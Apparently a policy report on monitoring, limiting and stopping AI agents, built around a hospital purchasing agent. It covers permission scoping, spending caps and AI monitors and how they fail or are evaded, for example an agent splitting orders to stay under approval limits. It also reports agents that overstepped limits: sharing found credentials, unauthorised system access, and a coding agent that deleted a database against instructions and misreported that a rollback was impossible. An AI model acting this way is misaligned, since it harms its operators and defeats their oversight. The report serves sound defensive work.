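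A rule requiring two signatures is also weaker when both signers are agents. Because AI models tend to make the same mistakes, Gekker and colleagues advise against relying on one agent to review another.

One recommendation is to give each agent a short-lived identity with permissions for one task, instead of letting it use all the permissions of the person who assigned the work.

1. On Monday, the purchasing manager asks the agent to restock surgical gloves.
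2. The access system creates an identity for this task. It can read the catalogue and order gloves from three suppliers, up to €6,000 in total, but it can't make payments.
3. Each time the agent tries to place an order, the ordering system checks the identity, item, supplier and amount.
4. On Friday the identity expires, and the ordering system refuses any further orders made with it.

If someone steals the agent's identity, they can order too many gloves but can't empty the hospital's bank account. The log also links each order to one task, which helps people work out later who was responsible. But the agent's notes, including any mistakes in them, may outlast its identity.

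The hospital also has to decide how its systems check permissions. A signed digital token can be verified quickly without contacting a central server, but it is harder to cancel. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the slower central check is usually fast enough for agents. The hospital's agent acts about once every 22 minutes, so a delay of a second wouldn't matter.

Gekker and colleagues propose shared technical standards, a catalogue of permission failures from early deployments, and prototypes for difficult cases such as financial transactions. They don't report tests of these proposals.

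### Limits enforced by software

If the hospital tells its agent never to pay a new bank account, the agent might still do so. For example, it might receive an email that appears to come from a glove supplier, giving a new account and demanding payment that day. The agent might treat the email as genuine or lose track of the instruction. The payment will still fail if the bank accepts payments only to accounts on a list that the agent can't edit. IMDA prefers this kind of limit, particularly for high-risk actions, because an agent may bypass or forget an instruction.

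Wei and Xiong prove more generally that text an agent reads can influence which permitted actions it takes but can't add new ones. The proof requires that every action pass through a checkpoint and that the system correctly describe everything each tool can do. The second condition is hard to meet for an outside service. Wei and Xiong also have not measured their design in a deployed system.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* makes the stronger claim that an agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however capable it becomes. This is true if the credential doesn't exist anywhere, but an agent may find one that was issued to someone else. In the July incident, one agent found working credentials and shared them with the others. The hospital therefore also has to keep its staff's passwords out of any files the agent can read.

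Software limits also don't change the agent's preferences. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) points out that external controls work regardless of what the model does, but don't show it which of its options needs less access. An agent may therefore keep proposing payments that the bank will refuse.

### Rules for the hospital's agent

The table sorts the agent's actions by the harm they could do and the authority they use. The ordering and payment systems would enforce these rules and block any action the table doesn't list.

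| Action | Possible harm | Authority used | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search prices and stock | Very low | Read only | Allowed |
| Write a note about a supplier | Low at first, but may affect later orders | Change its own memory | Allowed |
| Order a regular item for up to €5,000 from an approved supplier | Moderate | Commit money | Allowed |
| Pay up to €5,000 for an order with a signed delivery note | Moderate | Spend money | Allowed |
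| Order or pay for anything above €5,000 | High | Commit or spend more money | Approval needed |
| Substitute a product used in surgery, at any price | High: could injure a patient | Change clinical supplies | Approval needed |
| Add a supplier or change its bank details | High: could enable fraud | Decide who can receive money | Forbidden |
| Change its own limits or delete its logs | Very high | Control its own oversight | Forbidden |

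Price is a poor measure of harm for some of these actions. A €40 substitute suture needs approval and a €4,900 order of ordinary gloves doesn't, because the wrong suture could injure someone. The rule for small payments is looser than Wei and Xiong's, which would require fresh human approval for any spending that can't practically be reversed. But IMDA allows for a threshold, and the signed delivery note is evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

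These rules can't prevent omissions. An agent that never orders gloves breaks none of them, so somebody still has to check the shelves.

### Four orders of €4,500

Suppose the agent decides to buy €18,000 worth of gloves. A single order would need approval, but the agent places four orders of €4,500 and the system lets them all through. It may have done this because it had noted that large orders wait until morning, or because four wards each asked for gloves, without trying to evade the rule.

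The hospital can close this gap by also limiting the total. An order worth x euros would go through without approval only if

x ≤ 5,000 and S + x ≤ 10,000

where S is the value of all glove orders in the previous seven days. The first two orders bring S to €9,000. The third would bring the total to €13,500, so it waits for a clerk. The approval screen should show this total, because €4,500 looks harmless by itself.

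The result depends on what S includes. If it counts each supplier separately, the agent can send one order to each of four suppliers. If it resets every Monday, two orders on Sunday and two on Monday will pass. If it counts each agent separately, the hospital's 50 agents can each spend €9,000 on two such orders, or €450,000 in total. Wei and Xiong make the same point about tasks, since a budget of B for each of n tasks allows total spending of nB. They propose a shared budget that carries over from one task to the next.

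Even with a shared weekly limit, the agents could order €10,000 of gloves on days 1, 8, 15, 22 and 29, spending €50,000 in 30 days without approval. The hospital may therefore want a monthly limit as well.

Agents can also exceed a shared limit when they check it at the same moment. Suppose €6,000 remains in the budget. Two agents each see enough for a €4,500 order, and together they spend €9,000. Wei and Xiong solve this by having the system check the balance and reserve the money in a single step. The first agent reserves €4,500, and the second finds only €1,500 left. If an order times out, the agent retries it under the same reference number so the supplier's system can recognise the duplicate.

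Limits on totals don't prevent dangerous combinations of different actions. An agent that can read a hospital's operating schedule can predict how many gloves the wards will need, and one that can email suppliers can ask for quotes. An agent with both permissions could send patients' names from the schedule to a glove company. The hospital could remove the names before the agent sees the schedule, or block emails that contain anything from the schedule.

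Splitting the permissions between two agents may not help if the agents can pass information to each other. IMDA recommends several narrow agents instead of one all-powerful agent, but *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) warns that permissions held by different agents may combine across an organisation. The paper proposes checking for such combinations before deployment. Twelve permissions form 66 pairs, which a person could review in an afternoon, but they also form 220 groups of three. The hospital would do better to start with the few permissions that let an agent move money or send information outside the hospital.

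### Whether tight limits make the agent useless

Safin and Balta observe that an agent under very tight constraints offers negligible benefit. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) notes that fixed permissions may block access a task needs while allowing unrelated access to sensitive data. Systems with fixed rules also need very precise policies, as *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) points out. For example, the hospital's staff would have to define a "regular item" before the ordering system could enforce the table.

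But limits on authority can make more autonomy acceptable. Safin and Balta argue that an agent should have less power to do harm when people have fewer chances to correct it, and that reducing its power may allow it to work more independently. If the hospital's agent can only order regular items within a weekly budget, it can work through the night without a clerk. Suppose 60 of its 300 monthly actions that affect orders need approval. At one minute each, approvals take one hour a month, compared with five if a clerk approved all 300.

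Dayos's agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, which suggests that an agent under strict limits can still do plenty of useful work. But IT requests may be easier to sort than hospital purchases, and Dayos sells the product it describes. Singapore's Government Technology Agency found that constant approval requests burdened users of its coding agents, so it let the agents run some commands in a sealed environment without asking. This reduced the number of prompts while still containing mistakes.

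The objection is strongest when the most valuable actions are also dangerous. If the hospital wants an agent mainly to find new suppliers and negotiate unusual contracts, the rules above would stop the agent from completing much of that work. It could still research suppliers and draft contracts for a person to sign. If that saves too little time, the hospital shouldn't use an agent for the job.

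Refusing an agent's action can also do harm. IMDA advises organisations to deny actions by default when no approver is available. This works for most payments, because a supplier can usually wait until morning. It works less well if the hospital's agent needs to order sterile gloves at 2 a.m. for an operation at 7 a.m. The hospital could give the agent an emergency allowance of €1,000 a night with one approved supplier, and have a clerk review every use the next day.

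Researchers have no agreed way to weigh these drawbacks against the harm prevented. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests judging permission systems by wrongful refusals and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they stop. The hospital could start by counting how many of the 60 held actions its clerks later approve unchanged. If they approve 59, either the limits are too tight or the clerks have stopped reading the orders. The hospital could find out which by planting a few bad orders and checking whether the clerks catch them.

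## Monitoring an agent's whole course of action and reassessing it

Spending limits and approval rules can stop a hospital's purchasing agent from taking a forbidden action, but they can't show whether a month of permitted actions is going well. Continuous risk management means finding, judging and reducing risks for as long as the agent runs, not just before deployment.

When a hospital monitors and reassesses an agent's whole course of action, it combines four activities that people often confuse. Logging keeps a record of what the agent did. Monitoring compares that record with limits and expectations while the agent works. Evaluation measures how well the agent, or the monitor, handles cases where the evaluator knows the right answer. Reassessment revises the hospital's judgement of the risk, and possibly its decision to use the agent. A hospital can do some of these without the others,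 for example by keeping perfect logs that nobody reads, or by having clerks answer every alert while nobody reconsiders the agent's limits.

### From a log entry to a new assessment

Suppose gloves normally cost €6.00 a box. On day 3 the agent writes a wrong note about pack sizes, and from day 4 it orders 500 boxes every four days at €6.90. Each order costs €3,450, below the €5,000 approval threshold, and the orders are far enough apart to stay within the weekly limit. A monitoring system could still catch the overpayment.

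1. **Record.** The ordering system logs the item, price and supplier, the note the agent relied on, the version of the model and the permissions in force.
2. **Compare.** The order breaks no limit. Its price is 15% above last year's, but a single order triggers an alert only at 20%.
3. **Score the trajectory.** The system adds each overpayment of €450 to a running total.
4. **Alert.** On day 12 the total reaches €1,350, which is above the €1,000 at which the hospital wants to know.
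5. **Respond.** A clerk suspends glove orders, finds the note and corrects it.
6. **Revise the assessment.** The hospital had assumed that wrong notes were rare. It raises its estimate and has someone check the notes of its other 49 agents.

Without the running total, the agent would have placed seven such orders by day 30 and overpaid by €3,150. But a total reveals only the kind of harm it was designed to measure. The hospital would also need to track late deliveries, cancelled orders and the share of spending that goes to one supplier.

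The hospital also has to choose which price counts as normal. If the system recalculates the usual price each week from the agent's own orders, €6.90 will soon look normal. Last year's invoices avoid this problem but go out of date. If gloves become 15% more expensive everywhere, the alert on day 12 will be a false alarm. Current catalogue prices would be a better comparison, provided the agent doesn't supply them.

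The log should likewise come from the ordering system, not from the agent. Privacy law may limit how much of this record the hospital can keep.

### A proposed framework for agents

Gekker and colleagues propose a risk management framework built around this kind of monitoring. They consider NIST's framework and the ISO standards strong foundations, but less specific about an agent that keeps making decisions and updating its memory after deployment. Their framework would be a template for organisations to adapt, not a new compliance standard. The table applies its seven components to the purchasing agent.

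| Component | What the organisation would do | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and context | Define which systems and tools the agent may use, which decisions it may make and when it must ask a person. Possible technical controls include restricted capabilities, memory limits and separate privileges | The agent may order gloves but must ask before substituting a suture |
| Risk identification and analysis | Trace how the agent forms goals and makes, revises and carries out plans. Look for risks from long runs, repeated tool use, delayed feedback and adaptation. Detect and limit work outside the conditions tested | The system flags the agent's first order for an implant, because tests covered only disposable supplies |
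| Testing and validation | Simulate conflicting goals, hostile interference and missing information. Test whole trajectories, and use the results to identify safe and failure-prone planning | Staff replay last year's orders with some delivery notes missing |
| Risk control design | Name milestones that trigger an audit, a review or containment, such as writing to disk, changing system settings, using sensitive interfaces or creating sub-agents | A review takes place before the agent may create sub-agents |
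| Monitoring and detection | Follow decisions, changes of state and tool use in real time, with automated rule checks, anomaly detection and ways to withdraw permissions or roll back changes. Match the monitoring to the agent's autonomy | A running total tracks overpayments for gloves |
| Accountability and traceability | Record who authorised each configuration, permission and capability, and what supervision applied to each decision. Use the records to improve reporting and policy | The log shows who gave the agent its payment tool |
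| Risk evaluation and governance | Set acceptable risks, thresholds for intervention and standards of transparency with the people affected. Check current and expected behaviour against the organisation's goals, ethics and the law, and adapt as the agent's role changes | Surgeons help decide how many late deliveries are tolerable |

This is closer to a specification for a framework than a framework that a hospital could adopt now. It doesn't specify how large an overpayment should trigger an alert, how often to test the monitor or who may overrule it. Some of it may be impossible to carry out as written. For example, the hospital can read an agent's plans and notes, but these may not show how the agent formed its goals.

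Gekker and colleagues suggest three projects to work out the details: building a complete prototype, developing simulated environments and live monitoring systems, and defining capability triggers with records of who is accountable. They want the prototype designed as a whole because the rules about autonomy, tools, memory and escalation have to fit together.

### How much weight the expert ranking deserves

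The proposal's ranking, tenth in importance and fourth in cost-effectiveness, rests on the views of very few people. Gekker and colleagues recruited through professional networks and outreach to organisations. They invited 30 people to preliminary interviews, and five took part. Fourteen people then attended a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, and rated the importance of possible projects from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and researchers counted existing work on it. The paper combines these figures as

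cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Before averaging the importance ratings, the researchers converted the one-to-five scale to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a five counted ten times as much as a four. The proposal's average of 33.14 and the published spread of its ratings match two fives, three fours and two threes. If those were the ratings, only seven people scored it. If one of them had given a four instead of a five, the average would have fallen to about 20, below the averages of at least four projects that it outranked.

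The proposal ranked eleventh on one list and fifth on the other by raw score. It moved up one place on each because the researchers merged two overlapping areas on one list and left a higher-scoring project off the other.

Several contributors have commercial interests. One co-founded Watertight AI, which makes monitoring tools for agents, and three authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI companies and governments. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND, a research institute that employs several of the other authors, disclosed these interests in full to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias. The workshop's participants rated only the general idea, and individual specialists wrote the detailed proposals afterwards. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that experts want an agentic framework, and it doesn't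 show that they endorse this one.

### Rules that software checks during the run

A runtime policy is a set of rules that software checks while the agent works. The software can allow, refuse, delay or change an action, or refer it to a person. Koch offers a way to turn a general aim into such a rule, by writing it as seven items:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

| Symbol | Meaning | A rule for glove orders |
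|---|---|---|
| a | Who is acting | The purchasing agent |
| x | The type of action | Placing an order |
| r | The resource or outside effect to protect | The hospital's supplies budget |
| φ | The condition to check | This month's overpayments, including this order, are at most €1,000 |
| δ | The decision | Allow if the condition holds, otherwise ask a clerk |
| ε | The evidence to keep | A signed record of the prices and the decision |
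| o | The accountable owner | The purchasing manager |

The running total is more useful as a runtime rule. The monitor described earlier raised its alert after the third order, but the rule would hold that order before it reached the supplier.

Many aims don't work well as runtime rules. Koch recommends such rules when harm must be prevented in advance, the relevant facts are available to the software before the action, the rule is precise and needs little human judgement, mistakes are hard to undo, and the result leaves clear evidence. In Koch's purchasing example, a list of approved suppliers and an approval threshold of €5,000 fit these criteria well. A requirement that supplier rankings be "fair, explainable, and contestable" fits them poorly, so Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review. A hospital that tried to enforce fairness with a runtime rule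 might choose one like "no supplier may win more than 40% of orders", which is easy to enforce but could favour a bad supplier over a good one.

Koch places the checks between the agent and its tools, where software can inspect an action before it has any outside effect. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that works this way and follows NIST's four functions. Signed software and records support governing, and a single gateway for all outside actions helps with mapping. Programs score the agent's behaviour to measure risk, and a decision tree manages that risk by picking a response, such as continuing to track the agent, alerting someone or quarantining it. Several of the platform's designers work for security or consulting firms that could benefit from demand for such systems.

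### Monitors that share the agent's errors

Ordinary code can enforce precise rules, but judging whether a whole plan is sensible usually takes another AI model. That model may make the same mistakes as the agent, since models' errors tend to be correlated. In AAGATE, a single language model does the reasoning for every agent on the platform, including the one that checks compliance. If that model misreads a supplier's pack sizes, the purchasing agent may order the wrong quantity and the compliance agent may miss the error.

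Gekker and colleagues expect human review, limits built into hardware and formal verification (mathematical proof that software has a certain property) to be more independent. Simple arithmetic also helps. The running total of overpayments uses no language model that could misread a catalogue, but it would contain the same error if its reference price came from the agent's notes.

AI monitors also make many mistakes. In one test that Koch cites, leading models without specialised safeguards predicted the outcomes of actions on websites with less than 60% accuracy and recognised less than 60% of high-risk actions. In another test, a system that checked each step cut harmful tool calls under attack by 65% on average, and agents completed roughly 10% more of their legitimate work. Koch treats these results as only indicative. They date from before April 2026, so current models may do better,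 but a hospital would still need to measure its own monitor's error rate.

The hospital could test the monitor by planting known errors in a copy of the agent's work, such as a wrong price or a duplicate invoice, and counting how many it finds. The hospital should also count the ordinary orders that the monitor flags by mistake, because false alarms determine how much work the monitor creates for people.

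### Who reads the alerts

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of serious errors and wrongly flags 2% of all other actions. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a month and makes two serious errors, the hospital will get about 1.6 genuine alerts and 40 false ones, so only one alert in 26 will be genuine. If each alert takes ten minutes to investigate, the alerts from 50 such agents will take nearly 350 hours a month, the work of just over two full-time employees.

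Monitoring takes much less work than reviewing every action, which would require ten or more people at the hospital. But a clerk who has just dismissed 25 false alarms may also dismiss the real one, so alerts could cause the same fatigue as approval prompts.

Reducing false alarms to 0.2% would cut the total to about 280 alerts a month for all 50 agents, or 47 hours of work. The usual way to do this is to make the monitor less sensitive, but then it misses more errors. Grouping alerts by cause reduces their number without this drawback. If one wrong note affects ten orders, the clerk should get one alert that lists all ten, which is also easier to understand than ten separate alerts.

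The system could respond to some alerts automatically, for example by holding an unusual order until morning, but orders for urgent supplies would still require someone on call or an emergency allowance.

### CENTRY's running estimate of risk

A fixed threshold treats an overpayment of €999 as acceptable and one of €1,001 as alarming. A probabilistic monitor instead keeps an estimate of the risk and adjusts it after each observation. Suppose the hospital believes there is a 5% chance that a wrong note is affecting its glove orders. An order has a 60% chance of being unusually expensive if there is such a note, and a 10% chance if there isn't. After one expensive order, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a wrong note as

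(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 24%

A second expensive order raises the probability of a wrong note to 65%, and a third raises it to 92%. These figures assume that each order's price is independent of the others, whether or not there is a wrong note. If glove prices have risen everywhere, the hospital learns little more from three expensive orders than from one, and 92% is far too high.

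Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose *CENTRY*, a much more elaborate version of this idea for whole AI systems. CENTRY observes only what a system receives and does, and uses this to estimate hidden risks from the system's data, hardware and model.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x_t and a_t | What the AI system receives and what it does at step t |
| y_t = (x_t, a_t) | The interaction that CENTRY observes |
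| z_t | Hidden state, with a fast-changing part for the interaction and slow-changing parts for data, hardware and model risk |
| κ_t and q_t | CENTRY's beliefs about z_t before and after it observes y_t |
| ρ_t | Three risk ratings from 0 to 1, for data, hardware and model |
| B̄ | The highest acceptable value of each rating |
| c_t | An intervention, such as removing a data source, reducing computing power or requiring human approval |

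At each step, CENTRY first predicts the next interaction. Once it observes what happened, it calculates the surprise, −ln p(y_t), where p(y_t) is the probability it had given to that interaction. It then updates its beliefs about the hidden state, converts them into risk ratings and chooses an intervention. To learn from the observation, it adjusts its model to make the following quantity as large as possible:

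E_q[ln p(y_t | z_t)] − β × KL(q_t ‖ κ_t)

The left-hand term is higher when the new beliefs explain the observation well. KL measures how far those beliefs have moved from the old ones, and β sets the penalty for moving them. Finally, CENTRY carries each part of its beliefs forward to the next step:

κ_{t+1}(z_{t+1}) = ∫ p(z_{t+1} | z_t, y_t, c_t) q_t(z_t) dz_t

For each hidden state the system might be in now, it computes where that state could lead after the intervention, then weights the results by how likely each state is.

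Banerjee and Raju illustrate the cycle with an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. When asked about taking two drugs together, the assistant replies confidently, without a source, that no special review is needed. CENTRY had assigned such a reply a 4% probability, so the surprise is −ln(0.04) = 3.22, above the threshold of 2.5 for further investigation. The data-risk rating is 0.977, against an acceptable maximum of 0.3, while the hardware and model ratings stay below their limits. CENTRY therefore disables an unreliable source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may answer confidently. It predicts that the data-risk rating will then fall to about 0.02.

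Banerjee and Raju chose these numbers, including the assumed effect of the intervention, rather than obtaining them from tests, and they say nobody has yet validated CENTRY experimentally. They propose tests that change one component at a time to see whether the right rating changes, and comparisons with a system that has no regulation.

The paper also proves a long list of mathematical guarantees, each of which depends on assumptions about the system. One gives conditions under which all three risks stay within their limits for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. If CENTRY divides the permitted chance of failure equally, the chance of exceeding any one limit at any one step can be at most

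δ / (3T)

For 2,000 actions and a 5% overall chance of failure, the allowed violation rate is one in 120,000 per step. Any error in CENTRY's probability estimates has to fit within the same margin. Confirming a rate that low by observation alone would take about 360,000 actions without a violation, or 15 years of the agent's work. If CENTRY took one step a day, the allowed rate would rise to one in 1,800, but the agent would take about 67 actions between updates.

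CENTRY would also fit the purchasing agent imperfectly. A wrong supplier note would probably count as data risk, but CENTRY has no separate component for careless clerks or the other 49 agents. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge this and describe the three components as a first approximation. CENTRY chooses its intervention after observing an action, so it can make the next payment safer but can't stop the one that raised its risk estimate. A runtime rule can stop that payment if somebody has written the right rule, so the hospital would want precise rules for payments even if a system like CENTRY worked well.

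Banerjee and Raju point out that surprise can be an unreliable sign of harm, because a harmless action may be unexpected and a harmful one may be routine. If the agent has overpaid for gloves since its first day, for example, another expensive order will not seem unusual.

### Capability thresholds

Monitoring shows what an agent has done, but a new model may be able to do things that the old one never attempted. Capability thresholds are meant to deal with this by requiring a new assessment or stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found such thresholds in the policies of nine developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI.

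OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model under development reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after several days of internal tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold for hacking ability. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited that evidence and the attack on Hugging Face as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training.

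OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. With suitable tools and access, the model could find new software flaws and build working attacks on many well-defended systems without step-by-step direction. OpenAI released it two days later with stronger protections against harmful hacking, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026).

The threshold prompted a reassessment, and OpenAI acted before it was certain, which is sensible because certainty might come too late. But the company itself wrote the threshold, ran the internal tests and decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. Under the framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. That provides some separation within the company, but everyone involved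 still answers to an organisation that benefits from releasing the model.

Without seeing the evidence, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI's judgment of Astra was careful or convenient, though this doesn't show that the judgment was wrong. Independent assessors would help if they could choose their own questions and publish the answers. METR had less freedom than that when it investigated the July incident.

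A hospital can't test its supplier's model for hacking ability, but it should respond when a developer announces that the model has reached a threshold for that ability. A model that is better at finding security flaws may also be better at getting around spending limits. The hospital could check again that the agent can't edit the list of approved bank accounts or reach the staff's passwords, even if the agent's purchasing has been faultless.

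The hospital also needs its own triggers for reassessment. Gekker and colleagues list writing to disk and using sensitive interfaces as capability milestones, but an organisation often decides whether an agent may do these things, so they are partly changes in authority. A change to either the model or its permissions, such as access to a new payment tool, should trigger a review even if the other stays the same. So should an increase from one agent to 50, although it changes neither the model nor any agent's permissions.

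### Safety cases

When a threshold triggers a reassessment, a safety case sets out what the reassessment has to show. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities make it harder to analyse AI models as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants.

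OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. Once its staff use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, it guards against misuse and misalignment on a larger scale. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that OpenAI trains these models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. For research jobs, staff can also order a halt to the model's output, which takes effect within 35 seconds.

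The automatic stop is a good example of a runtime rule because its condition is precise and it takes effect without waiting for a reviewer, who may be tired. It also tests an assumption in the safety argument. If the case for continuing a training run depends on the model being offline, a single internet connection disproves that part of the case, even if the model did no harm.

The hospital could write a much shorter safety case for its purchasing agent. The main claim might be that the agent is unlikely to delay an operation in the next 30 days. It would depend on several assumptions that people can check:

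- the agent runs on the model that the hospital tested;
- the ordering system holds any substitute for a surgical product until a person approves it;
- somebody checks the stock of critical supplies every week;
- staff find and correct wrong notes within ten days.

Each assumption needs a monitor and a person who must act if the assumption fails. In the glove example, the agent wrote the wrong note on day 3 and the alert came on day 12, so the hospital only just met its ten-day limit. If a similar note about sterile gloves had taken two weeks to find, the hospital would have had to reopen the safety case, even if no operation had been delayed.

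The purchasing department shouldn't make that decision alone, because it may be reluctant to give up an agent that saves it work. The head of surgery, who would have to cancel the operations, should also be able to demand a reassessment.

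## Undoing, containing and stopping an agent's actions

If a hospital's purchasing agent pays €4,800 to the wrong supplier, the hospital has three separate jobs. Undoing the action means getting the money back. Containing its effects means keeping the mistake from spreading, for example by blocking further payments to that supplier and correcting the agent's notes. Stopping the agent means preventing it from acting at all. Stopping the agent doesn't recover the €4,800, and if the hospital only recovers the money, the agent may make the same mistake again the next night.

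### How reversible an action is

An action's reversibility depends on how much of the earlier situation people can restore, how much money and effort that takes, and how long they have to do it. An action can be easy to reverse by one of these measures and hard by another.

| Action | What the hospital can restore | Cost | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to a supplier that includes patients' names | Very little: the supplier may delete the message, but somebody may have read it | Staff time, and telling the patients | A few seconds, if the mail system delays sending |
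| Deleted file with a nightly backup | Everything up to last night's copy | An hour's work and up to a day of lost changes | Until the backup system overwrites the copy |
| Paid invoice | All the money, if the supplier cooperates | Staff time, perhaps legal fees | Easy until the bank releases the payment, harder afterwards |
| Cancelled order for a scarce medicine | The order, but not its place in the queue | Possibly a postponed treatment | Until the supplier promises the stock to another hospital |

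The cancelled order is the easiest action to misclassify. A programmer might reasonably mark cancelling as reversible, because it is normally how people undo an order and the agent can always place the order again. That would be correct for gloves, but cancelling an order for a medicine that three hospitals are waiting for may be final within minutes. The hospital therefore can't judge reversibility from the name of the tool. It could keep a list of products in short supply and require approval to cancel orders for them.

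A backup helps only if it works and the agent can't delete it too, and what the agent says about either is unreliable. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database after he told it to make no changes. The agent told him that a rollback couldn't restore the data, but he tried one and it worked. An agent could as easily call a deletion harmless when no backup exists, so the hospital should practise restoring its files before it needs to.

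### Effects that nobody can undo

The destruction in Lemkin's case turned out to be reversible. Many of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in 2026 involved unauthorised access, which may be impossible to reverse even when it destroys nothing. *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* (罗, 2026), a commentary in the Beijing News, reports that by mid-September OpenAI had found about 24 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, had notified dozens of outside organisations, and expected a full review to take months.

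In June, an agent entered a system connected with Australia's public health insurance without permission. OpenAI told the Australian government in September, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the timing and manner of the notice unacceptable. Nobody can undo an agent's reading of a record. The owner can still change passwords, close the security gap and find out what else the agent reached, but only after somebody reports the intrusion. A three-month delay in telling the owner is therefore a failure of containment, whatever the agent did with the data.

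### The six agencies' guidance

Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries have published advice on limiting the damage agents can do. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies involved, announced it on 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate publishes the text as *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also publishes it. The agencies treat agents as part of ordinary cybersecurity and want organisations to extend their existing protections to cover them. They sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with a hypothetical scenario.

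| Risk | What it covers | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone impersonates it | An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent, then changes contracts and approves payments |
| Design and configuration | Insecure choices made during setup | A support agent relies on old permission checks, which lets an attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds |
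| Behaviour | The agent misreads its goal, finds a loophole, deceives people or obeys a malicious request | An insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them |
| Structural | Failures spread between connected agents and tools | Agents keep replanning until the system is overloaded, then accept one another's invented results |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace why something happened | Several agents approve a wrong payment, and their scattered logs don't show which one caused it |

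The procurement scenario resembles the hospital's situation. The organisation gives its agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to trust whatever it produces. Because the attacker acts through the agent's identity, the logs look normal and staff notice late. That delay can make the agent's actions harder to undo, since a bank may be able to recall a fraudulent payment on the first day but not in the third week.

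The recommended practices cover an agent from design to daily use. Developers should give each agent its own cryptographic identity, keep agents with different functions apart, and test them in isolated environments against simulated attacks. Organisations should then deploy an agent in phases, expanding its access and independence as evidence accumulates and reducing them after failures. Once the agent is running, they should monitor its internal steps as well as its outputs, limit how fast it can use resources, and prevent it from writing to its own logs.

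To limit irreversible harm, the agencies want organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to have a person approve those where a mistake would be serious. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A request to delete logs should stay in quarantine until a person reviews it. When an agent is uncertain, it should stop and refer the matter to a person.

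The agencies recommend having a way to return an agent to an earlier version that behaved well, but this does not undo the agent's purchases, messages or deletions. They also suggest that redundant agents check one another's outputs and that several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes. Since AI models tend to make the same mistakes, approval from three similar agents may be only slightly more reliable than approval from one. The scenarios are invented, and the guidance contains no measurements of how much harm its practices prevent.

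### Whether "low-risk tasks only" still fits

The agencies' best-known advice, to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, no longer describes how organisations use them. The guidance itself opens by saying that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and Singapore's case studies include an agent that runs a payroll. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security kept the sentence containing this advice when it modified its edition on 10 September 2026.

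The advice to use agents only for low-risk work could still be sound, because organisations can adopt something widely before it is safe. But if the restriction is permanent, many of the other recommendations are pointless, since an agent confined to low-risk work would never need human approval for a high-impact action. The restriction could also be meant as a starting point, which would fit the closing advice to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks". This second reading makes better sense of the whole document, although the sentence itself says "only".

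The hospital would find it more useful to apply the rule to individual actions than to the whole agent. Ordering a regular box of gloves within a budget, with a right to cancel, is low-risk, but the same agent might also cancel an order for a scarce medicine, which is not. The agencies ask for controls that keep an agent approved for low-risk work from moving on to riskier work without human involvement. These would let the hospital permit the glove order and block the cancellation. Under this approach, many low-risk actions can still add up to a serious loss.

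Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to favour "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". This costs money, because the hospital might have to use a second supplier that charges more, or pay for the right to cancel. How much it should pay depends on how often it expects to reverse something.

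### Staged execution

Approving actions in advance makes the agent wait, and reviewing them afterwards may come too late. Staged execution is a compromise in which the agent proceeds provisionally and the system rolls back its changes if a person refuses approval. Databases have long done something similar by grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. The quarantine for log deletions is simpler because it holds the action back instead of carrying it out provisionally.

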